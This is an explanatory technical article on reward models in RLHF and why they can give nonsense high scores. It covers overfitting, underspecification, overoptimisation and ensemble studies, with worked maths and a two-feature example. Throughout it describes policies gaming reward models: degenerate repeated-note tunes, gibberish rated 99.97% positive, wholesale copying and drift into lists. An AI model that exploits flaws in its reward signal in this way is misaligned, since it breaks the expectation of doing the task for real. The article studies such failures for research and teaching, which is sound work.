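# Why reward models can score nonsense highly: overfitting, surface patterns and tests of generalisation

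## What a reward model does, and an early case of one that rewarded repetition

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that should reflect the response's quality. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read the millions of responses that training can require. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model learns to reproduce those choices, and its scores are then used to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

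A reward model's scores are only as good as what it learned from its comparisons. Sometimes it gives a high score to nonsense, meaning a response that is incoherent, degenerate or unrelated to the prompt and that any competent reader would reject. The risk is greatest when the network is small or the comparisons are few. An early and unusually well-documented case, which involved folk music, had both a small network and few comparisons.

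### Twenty-three rounds of folk tunes

Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to make a language model write better tunes. The model was the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. Branwen had already trained it on tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text format that uses letters for notes. Such models tended to get stuck in loops, and Branwen expected a reward model to fix that first, since a token repeated twenty times in a row seems easy to penalise.

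The method came from OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but the published code worked only with the 124-million-parameter version. In each round, Branwen trained the reward model, trained the policy against it for some hours, listened to pairs of the resulting tunes for about ten seconds each, and added the ratings to the training data. After about 23 rounds and more than 40 hours of listening, Branwen had 7,429 hand ratings, a slight overcount because each tie was entered as two ratings, one for each side.

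Successive runs collapsed into repetition. The policy still wrote a plausible heading, with a title such as "Cream Pot", a metre and a key, but then printed the same note until it reached the length limit. Other tunes alternated between two notes for many lines. When Branwen rated a loop as bad and retrained, that loop disappeared, but a day or so later the next run produced a different one. The loops grew somewhat more complicated over time, which suggests that the reward model was improving, but slowly and one counterexample at a time.

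To save labour, Branwen compiled by hand a blacklist of well over a hundred fragments of degenerate tunes. Any tune containing one of them automatically lost its comparison, as did any tune that would not convert to a playable audio file. According to a comment in the code, the small reward model apparently could not "observe" the general pattern that exact repetition is bad. The automatic results brought the total to 25,508 comparisons. Human judgements, all made by one person, accounted for less than a third of them.

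For the final test, Branwen stopped a training run before the expected collapse and compared the tuned model's tunes blind with the original model's. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, about 44%. Chance alone would give an average of 105 wins, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the result is consistent with the tuned model being no different or slightly worse. The test favoured the tuned model in one respect, because it left out the part of training in which the notes began to repeat.

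Branwen first suspected that there were too few ratings, since OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for summarisation. The training settings may also have been poor, as there had been no systematic search for better ones. Branwen also guessed that the pairs were less informative than OpenAI's. OpenAI's raters compared continuations of the same opening passage, whereas Branwen compared whole tunes that had nothing in common, and a verdict on two nearly identical items carries more information. Branwen also wondered whether the automatic verdicts had led the reward model to focus on faults of notation rather than musical ones, and whether a network trained on each tune in only one pair might memorise the pairs.

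A shortage of ratings is an incomplete explanation, given the OpenAI results. With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues produced story continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. But their network was six times larger than Branwen's, their continuations were 24 tokens long rather than 256, and each rating picked the best of four. The projects differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Branwen also tried poetry but gave up after a few rounds, too soon to help settle the question, because the poems took too long to judge and each was flawed in a different way.

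### From comparisons to a score

A language model's final layer assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2), and these numbers are converted into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the common form, in which the network reads the prompt and response together and the new layer computes a weighted sum of the entries in the internal representation at the last token. In the smallest GPT-2, that representation has 768 entries, so the new layer has fewer than a thousand numbers. These start out random, so any information about language or music that the reward model has at the start comes from the layers it inherits from the language model.

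Training needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about a choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

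The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

With equal scores the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it, and the loss does not determine their absolute level. Ziegler and colleagues extended the loss to four candidates, where the probability of choosing one is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores. They then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model.

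Both they and Lambert recommend a single pass through the comparisons, because further passes invite overfitting. Ziegler and colleagues ran into overfitting when they tried to use one network as both reward model and policy. They had at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model but two million episodes for training the policy, and keeping the reward model up to date meant going over the same labels many times, so they went back to separate networks.

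### Two ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Neither model's weights change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's original one. The standard measure of this difference is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

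For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each response the policy could write has a score percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1, while the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The ratio of new to old probability is therefore also n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The divergence is the average of this logarithm for the highest of n draws. Since log u then averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

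OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this quantity to measure how much optimisation has taken place. If we draw responses until one falls in a chosen set, the quantity equals the negative logarithm of that set's probability. So restricting the policy to a set that it would hit about once in 370 tries also gives a value of 5.9 nats.

The formula is an upper limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the common claim that it is exact, using a model with only two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never contain a duplicate, as is normal for replies of more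 than a few words.

The other use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong quickly, so the quantity to be maximised includes a penalty:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, ρ the original model and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty averages β times the KL divergence. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it keeps the output varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their story task, it was also the only part of the reward that encouraged coherence, because the raters judged style. When they trained a policy without the penalty, directly against a classifier of positive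 and negative Amazon reviews, the policy produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", which the classifier rated on average as 99.97% likely to be positive.

For a fixed penalty strength β, the policy that maximises R multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). At β = 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code for the description task, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival by about 800. Branwen thought that setting too restrictive for music and began at 0.02, where the same lead multiplies it by e^50. The code adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which Branwen also raised, from 6 nats to 25. The weak penalty can't be the only cause of the collapse, although it looks like an obvious one. When Branwen went back to a stronger penalty, the policy held steady for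 a long stretch and then collapsed all at once.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against comparing the two methods by that measure. The 25 nats should therefore not be read as a best-of-n figure, which would correspond to n of about 200 billion. KL divergence is still informative within one method. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), which trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter one, found that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL budget, whichever is smaller. For 7,429 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.9. The relation holds only up to constant factors, so this is only a hint that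 the comparisons held too little information to support much of a 25-nat budget.

### Overfitting, failure out of distribution, and overoptimisation

Explanations of why reward models score nonsense highly often treat three different faults as one. These faults can contribute to one another, but each can also occur alone, and they have different remedies.

A reward model is overfitted when it fits its training comparisons in ways that do not carry over to new ones, even new ones of the same kind. Suppose a team trains a reward model for ten passes on 1,000 comparisons. It reaches 99% pairwise accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher) on those comparisons, but only 62% on fresh ones with the same sort of prompts, the same policy and the same raters. That reward model is overfitted, even if it has never scored unusual text and nobody uses it to select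 or train anything.

Out-of-distribution failure occurs when a reward model misjudges inputs unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a training set in which longer answers are always better. A reward model that learns to favour length has learned something true of that data, and it will pass any test on held-out comparisons from the same source. It fails on answers longer than those it has seen, where extra length no longer helps. This can happen without overfitting or optimisation. A person could paste a single note repeated two hundred times into a reward model for music and get a high score.

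Overoptimisation means pushing the policy towards higher scores until true quality falls. This often happens because the policy produces text unfamiliar to the reward model, and Gao and colleagues expected this to account for most of the decline they measured. They also point out that it can happen when the raters' choices differ from what people really want. A reward model could then predict the raters perfectly, on both new and ordinary text, and still train the policy towards the wrong goal. Something close to this happened in the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues. Their policy copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did make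 the summaries more accurate, so it's hard to say that quality fell, but the raters were evidently rewarding something other than a good summary.

In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the same textbook, Lambert distinguishes overfitting, which shows as a gap in performance between two sets of data on one task, from overoptimisation, in which the policy does get better at the measure but the measure is wrong. Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting can itself count as a case of a measure failing once it becomes a target, with the score on a finite sample as the measure. The two views are compatible as long as it is clear whether the reward model is being optimised against its comparisons or the policy against the reward model.

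Branwen's repeated notes were certainly overoptimisation, but their cause is less clear. The first loops were probably unlike anything in the early ratings, but in the later rounds new loops still scored well even though the data contained thousands of comparisons that loops had lost. Either the reward model had memorised particular loops, which would be overfitting, or each new loop was strange enough to be out of distribution, or a network of that size could not represent repetition in general. Deciding between these explanations would require the model's pairwise accuracy on tunes it had never seen, measured separately for familiar loops, new loops and ordinary tunes.

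## What training on comparisons leaves undetermined

A reward model can correctly rank the responses in every training comparison, and in every new comparison of the same kind, and still give nonsense an arbitrary score. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses that people compared. Many scoring functions therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, yet they can give very different scores to text that appears in none of them.

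### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding one constant to all scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If C(x) is any function of the prompt alone, then

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about cookery and take 50 from every answer about tax law, and the loss would stay the same. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score is not an absolute measurement.

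Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x does no harm as long as the scores only rank answers to one prompt. Best-of-n picks the same response whatever the constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That policy's probability for each response includes a factor of e^(r/β). Adding C(x) multiplies this factor by e^(C(x)/β) for every response, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

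The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts (for example, to keep only answers above a threshold) or combines several reward models. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them −8 and −7. If a developer cautiously takes the lower score for each response, the second model always decides the outcome, only because its scores are lower. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty to the loss, 0.01 times the square of (r_preferred + r_rejected), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

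Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises a good answer and a string of gibberish by the same amount, so it can't change their order or explain why nonsense scores highly. To explain that, we have to look at pairs of answers that nobody compared.

### Responses outside the comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley–Terry training recovers. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a training example consists of prompt x with y preferred to y′. The preference recorded in the data is then

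ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

They prove that the expected loss, up to a constant and a scale factor, is the KL divergence between this recorded preference and the one the reward model predicts, averaged over the compared pairs. If some set of scores can reproduce the recorded preferences, the best-fitting reward model matches them on practically every pair that occurs. For a pair that never occurs, ω is zero divided by zero and the pair has no weight in the average, so the guarantee does not cover it.

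Chains of comparisons can fill some gaps, because if people compared A with B and B with C, the fitted scores imply how A would do against C. *ResponseRank* (2025) recalls the classical condition for a fixed list of items: the comparisons determine every score, up to one constant added to all of them, if every item can be reached from every other by steps from a winner to an item it beat. A language model can produce too many responses for such a list, so the links between them have to come from shared features. *ResponseRank* concludes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Gibberish that was never compared with anything is linked to ordinary text only through whatever features they share.

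*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves, for reinforcement learning in general, that people's noisy choices between arbitrary fragments of behaviour, including single steps and empty fragments, would completely determine the reward for every step that can happen. The noise helps, because how often people choose the worse option reveals how much worse it is. In practice, the problem is which pairs people compare. In the usual procedure, as *Direct Preference Optimization* describes it, both responses come from a language model already trained on good examples, and such a model seldom writes nonsense.

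More comparisons of the same kind do not always help, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows with a small counterexample. One feature lowers the true reward by 1 and another raises it by 0.1. The four options have both features (−0.9), only the harmful one (−1), neither (0) or only the helpful one (0.1). All but one of the n comparisons are between the first two options, which both have the harmful feature, so these comparisons give no information about its effect. The only evidence about that effect is the remaining comparison, between the second and third options, and it favours the wrong option about 27% of the time. When it does, and n is above 500, the fitted model picks one of the two worst options at least half the time. Increasing n further, even to a million, does not help, because the added comparisons are all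 between the first two options.

### A constructed example with two features

The same gap can be made as wide as possible in an invented case. JSON is a plain-text format for data that encloses labelled values in curly braces. Let a reward model have only two features, b for "is in JSON braces" and s for "makes sense", each equal to 0 or 1:

r = w_b·b + w_s·s.

In every training comparison, a sensible JSON response beats a sensible prose response. The difference in score is w_b·(1 − 0) + w_s·(1 − 1) = w_b, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−w_b)), and its gradients are

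∂loss/∂w_b = −σ(−w_b) and ∂loss/∂w_s = 0.

Each training step raises w_b and leaves w_s at its starting value, say 0.1. No finite value of w_b minimises the loss, so its size depends on when training stops. Starting from zero, with a learning rate of 1, it reaches 10 after roughly 22,000 steps. The scores are then:

| Response | b | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible JSON | 1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| Gibberish in braces | 1 | 0 | 10 |
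| Sensible prose | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish without braces | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward model has 100% pairwise accuracy on its training data and on any held-out comparisons made the same way. It also gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 that people would prefer gibberish in braces to sensible prose.

Sensible JSON still scores slightly higher than gibberish in braces, but only because w_s happened to start above zero. If it had started at −0.1, the gibberish would score higher. When a policy trains on these scores with a penalty strength of 0.02, which Branwen used for music, even a lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative probability by e^5, or about 150.

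Fixing the free constants would make matters worse in this example. With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the loss gains the term 0.01·(w_b + 2w_s)², which is smallest when w_s = −w_b/2. Every training response makes sense, so the weight on sense, w_s, adds the same amount to all their scores, as a constant would, and training would push it below zero. Gibberish in braces would then outscore sensible JSON by a wide margin. A real network has many other ways to shift its scores, so this result is peculiar to the example, but it shows that fixing the zero point and teaching coherence are separate problems.

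Now suppose there are 400 such comparisons and we add one in which sensible prose beats gibberish prose. The gradient on w_s is no longer zero, and by the time w_b reaches 10, w_s is about 4. Gibberish in braces still outscores sensible prose, 10 to about 4. Reversing that order reliably requires comparisons in which sensible prose beats gibberish in braces, because only those train w_s to exceed w_b.

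### JSON against prose in TinyLlama

A small exercise from December 2025 comes close to this set-up. *Reward Modeling: Scoring LLM Outputs*, a tutorial on the mrrostam blog, builds a reward model from TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trains it on comparisons that all favour JSON over free text. An earlier post, *Teaching a Small LLM to Prefer JSON Over Prose* (2025), contains the code that generates the 500 pairs. For each pair, the code picks a topic, a category and two of the topic's features, then writes them once as a JSON object and once as a stock sentence that describes the topic as a popular example of its category that supports the two features. Both responses are coherent, answer the prompt and state the same facts.

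The author trained on 400 pairs and kept 100 for validation. The loss fell almost to zero in about five steps, and by the end of the first pass pairwise accuracy was 100% on both sets. The validation result rules out little beyond the crudest kind of memorisation, since the same templates produced both sets. Every JSON response ends in a closing brace and every prose response in a full stop, so a rule that checked only the last character would also have scored 100%. The loss started at 0.52, below the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally, so the randomly initialised scoring layer probably gave JSON higher scores before any training.

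The author then scored JSON and free-text answers to three prompts, one of them on a topic absent from the training data. The JSON answer scored higher each time, with scores in the range of plus or minus 10. The exercise confirms that training on comparisons in which coherence never varies can produce perfect accuracy. The author did not test gibberish, so it is unknown whether this network would also give 10 points to gibberish in braces. Pretraining had given TinyLlama a good deal of knowledge about language, which the two-feature model lacks.

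### Same accuracy, different scores

If comparisons leave much undetermined, reward models trained on the same data should agree on data similar to it and diverge elsewhere. This is called underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which found that language models differing only in their random seeds relied on different shortcuts. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues looked for underspecification in reward models in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023). *Helping or Herding?* is the longer version of that work.

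The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models learned from human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For the third task, writing summaries faithful to a news article, they learned from labels on single examples.

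On held-out data from the same source, the 25 reward models were almost interchangeable. For the assistant task, mean accuracy was 66.7%, 68.5% and 69.2% at the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.7 points or less. The researchers then let each reward model choose the best of n responses from a policy and had the others score its choices. The results for Reddit summaries at n = 64 were:

| | 220M | 770M | 3B |
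|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 65.8% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Score of the chosen summary, from the reward model that chose it | 1.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Score from reward models with the same pretraining | 1.91 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Score from reward models with different pretraining | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Two reward models choose the same summary, same pretraining | 59% | 55% | 43% |
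| Two reward models choose the same summary, different pretraining | 30% | 26% | 26% |

The 3-billion-parameter reward models gave a single random summary an average score of 0.67. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score for that pick was 2.21 points higher on average. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points, about three-quarters of the first figure, when scored by those with different pretraining. Even 1.68 may overstate the improvement, because all the models learned from the same comparisons and could share errors that this method can't detect.

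Differences in pretraining seed consistently caused more disagreement between reward models than differences in fine-tuning seed. The larger models were more accurate, but they agreed with one another less often about the best summary. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found that the scores of ten reward models built on Google's Gemma-2B-IT differed by more than a constant shift.

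When reward models disagree in this way, one remedy is to combine several in an ensemble and hope that their errors cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, and judged the results with a larger T5 reward model. At the 3-billion-parameter size, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 Reddit summaries beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. A fine-tuning ensemble that used the mean raised this to 87.3%, and a pretraining ensemble raised it to 90.0%. On the assistant task, with the best of 32 responses, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

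Reinforcement learning was a harsher test. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 with 220-million-parameter reward models for Reddit summaries, the larger model's average score for the policy's summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble that averaged its members' scores. The ensemble prevented much of the decline, but not all of it. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores rose as the penalty weakened. But when the researchers used PaLM-2-Large as the judge, a separate model that had not learned from the same comparisons, they saw more cases in which further optimisation lowered quality.

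The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained for the assistant task drifted into writing lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half in the outputs of policies trained against three of the five members, and against the ensemble. Since the comparisons gave no obvious reason to reward lists, the reward models must have learned to do so from something that correlated with lists, or from what the models had in common before fine-tuning. Policies trained to summarise showed similar drifts in length and copying. All the members also gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question, although averaging helped with an off-topic reply that one member had scored too highly.

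In the two-feature example, five copies trained from different starting values of w_s would all give gibberish in braces a score of 10. The copies differ only in how many points they give for sense, and gibberish has none, so an ensemble that subtracts points for disagreement would leave its score unchanged.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement among reward models on a policy's responses, which were mostly fluent even when they were bad. This disagreement is strong evidence that comparisons do not fully determine the scores real networks give, but it is weaker evidence about gibberish, which they did not test systematically.

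### How much pretraining helps

A real reward model's failures should be milder than those in the example, because it has far more information available than one number for braces and another for sense. It inherits all but its last layer from a language model, which almost certainly learned something about what makes sense while learning to predict text. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the semantic understanding already present in a language model as the reason developers build reward models this way.

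Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, supply the mathematics for judging how much milder. Let h be the internal representation that the network computes for a prompt and response, and suppose that only the final scoring layer changes in training. One step on a comparison with responses y⁺ (preferred) and y⁻ (rejected) then changes the score of some unseen response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

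Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. An unseen response's score rises in proportion to how far its representation extends along the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. In the two-feature example that direction is (1, 0), so gibberish in braces gains as much as sensible JSON. In a real network, gibberish in braces may have a representation quite unlike that of well-formed JSON. If it extends only a third as far along the same direction, it gains a third as much.

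Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the reply. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained reward models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. On paraphrases, reward models with a scoring layer on top of a pretrained network were right every time. A second kind of reward model, which takes its score from the probability that a language model assigns to each token of the response, was right only about 2% of the time. A few sentences were therefore enough for the first kind to apply a preference to new words with the same meaning. However, all the test sentences were fluent English, and every training pair contrasted agreement with disagreement, the distinction being tested. When they trained the whole network on a general set of chat comparisons, accuracy did drop on paraphrased and translated responses.

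Reward models also get more from pretraining than a sense of coherence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Two of these models came from one developer, who had trained them on the same comparisons but built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favoured variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own Gemma and Llama pairs with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons largely removed it, but even that many did not close the gap between either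 model and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

This partly supports the reply, because whatever a network has learned about coherence should be similarly durable. But it also means that where the comparisons don't determine the score, it depends on the choice of base model, in ways nobody chose. A network that can tell sense from nonsense also still has to learn which should score higher, and for that its scoring layer needs some comparisons in which the preferred response is the more sensible one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises earlier work which found that a feature's influence depends both on how easily a network can extract it after pretraining and on the evidence for it in fine-tuning. Human comparisons usually provide some evidence for coherence, because worse answers tend to be a little less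 coherent, but the JSON pairs provided none.

The reply has limits, since Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can still score gibberish above meaningful reference answers. In cases between that result and the two-feature example, the severity of the problem should depend mainly on how differently the pretrained network represents nonsense and sense, and on whether the comparisons include coherent responses that beat incoherent ones, especially incoherent ones with an otherwise favoured feature. The difference in representation is likely to be smaller in a small network and may vary with the type of nonsense.

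It would be easy to measure directly how much braces and sense each affect the TinyLlama reward model's scores. One could take some new prompts and score four responses to each: sensible JSON, gibberish in braces, sensible prose and gibberish without braces. In the two-feature example, braces are worth 10 points and sense 0.1. If the results for TinyLlama were similar, pretraining would have helped little. If gibberish in braces scored well below sensible prose, pretraining would have provided information missing from the 500 comparisons.

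## Overfitting, few comparisons and small models

The gaps described so far would remain even if every label were correct. In practice, some labels are wrong, and there are rarely enough labels. A large network can memorise each wrong label if it trains on the data enough times. A very small network, or one trained on very few comparisons, may hardly learn to judge quality.

### How training memorises labels

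Suppose a reward model's training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model's weights ranks every pair correctly. Starting from that setting, doubling the final layer's weights doubles every margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The rankings stay the same, but the loss falls. For a pair with a margin of 2, the loss falls to 0.018 when the margin doubles and to 0.0003 when it doubles again. As in the JSON example, the loss has no minimum, so the margins keep widening for as long as training runs, though more and more slowly.

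Wide margins between scores can raise a reward model's loss on new comparisons because people disagree about which response is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that its labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, a labeller would pick the majority's favourite about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A reward model that always gave the majority's favourite the higher score would then match the labeller's choice on about 84% of new comparisons, whatever its margins. Its loss would be lowest, at 0.44, with a margin of 1.7, and would rise to 0.81 at a margin of 5 and 1.60 at a margin of 10. Both of the wider margins do worse than equal scores, which give a loss of 0.69.

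For a feature that occurs in many comparisons, such as a polite tone, training stops increasing the margin m at about 1.7. In 84 of 100 pairs the label pushes the margin up with a force of σ(−m), and in the other 16 it pushes the margin down with a force of σ(m). The two forces balance at m = log(84/16). A feature that occurs in only one pair, such as an unusual name, has no other labels to oppose it, so each pass over that pair adds to its weight and training continues past 1.7. At the balance point, the push is 0.84 for a wrongly labelled pair and only 0.16 for a correctly labelled one.

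During the first pass through the training data, every comparison is new, so details learned from one pair seldom help with another. From the second pass on, the same details recur, and the network can lower its loss by recognising them. Suppose a labeller mistakenly preferred a rambling answer that mentions Lisbon. After several passes, the network may score other rambling answers a few points higher if they contain the word "Lisbon".

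Wide margins raise the loss without changing the ranking, so overfitting can show up in the loss but not in the accuracy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and at every size the loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes reward models trained for five passes whose held-out accuracy had not dropped significantly. These results are compatible, though the two teams used different data.

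Wide margins between scores matter in reinforcement learning, though they may not matter to a developer who only ranks answers to one prompt. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty strength β. An overfitted reward model can therefore weaken the penalty's effect even if nobody changes β, unless the developers rescale the scores after training, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

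Lambert and others recommend training for a single pass over the training data to avoid overfitting. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a reward model that was trained for only one pass even though its dataset was fairly small. That model started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so large networks need the same precaution.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

Repeated data can make a reward model overfit in a single pass. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked the InstructGPT labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because it trained on each response several times.

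The 36 pairs also hold less information than 36 separate judgements. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry.

OpenAI's solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that they contribute to a single update. This also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once. Accuracy and loss on held-out data both improved considerably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the loss averages over the pairs from each prompt. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

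Shared prompts can also spoil a test for overfitting. Suppose a team pools the pairs from many rankings of nine responses, then holds out one randomly chosen pair from each ranking as a test. If the held-out pair is A and B, with A ranked higher, and they are not neighbours in the ranking, some response C lies between them, and the training data contain both "A beats C" and "C beats B". This is true of 28 of the 36 possible pairs. A reward model that had memorised a score for each training response, and learned nothing general about quality, would get all 28 right. If it guessed at random on the other eight, its expected accuracy would be 89%.

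Splitting the data by prompt, or by something broader, addresses this problem. OpenAI split the InstructGPT data by user, so that no user had prompts in both the training and test sets, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. To test for overfitting to particular labellers, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the preferences of the unseen group, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. So the reward models had learned a little about individual tastes, but most of what they learned carried over to new labellers.

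### One rare comparison

Averaging over many labels removes much of the noise from common kinds of response, but not from rare ones. Zhu and colleagues give an example like the four-option one described earlier, with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the good response and one of the bad ones, and only one comparison between the good response and the other bad one.

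Here too, the single comparison favours the bad response about 27% of the time. When it does, nothing in the data contradicts it, and the loss is lowest when the rare bad response scores infinitely higher than the good one. Training would never reach that point, but a strongly optimised policy will settle on the rare response once it scores higher than the good one at all. This is the same fault as the memorised word "Lisbon", in a model with only one number per response.

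The example also shows why stopping early helps. If all three scores start equal, one step of training changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. With typical results, and with the rare comparison going the wrong way, this difference is 461 for the good response, −462 for the common bad response and +1 for the rare bad response. The good response is therefore far ahead after one step, because the single rare comparison has much less effect than the thousand common ones.

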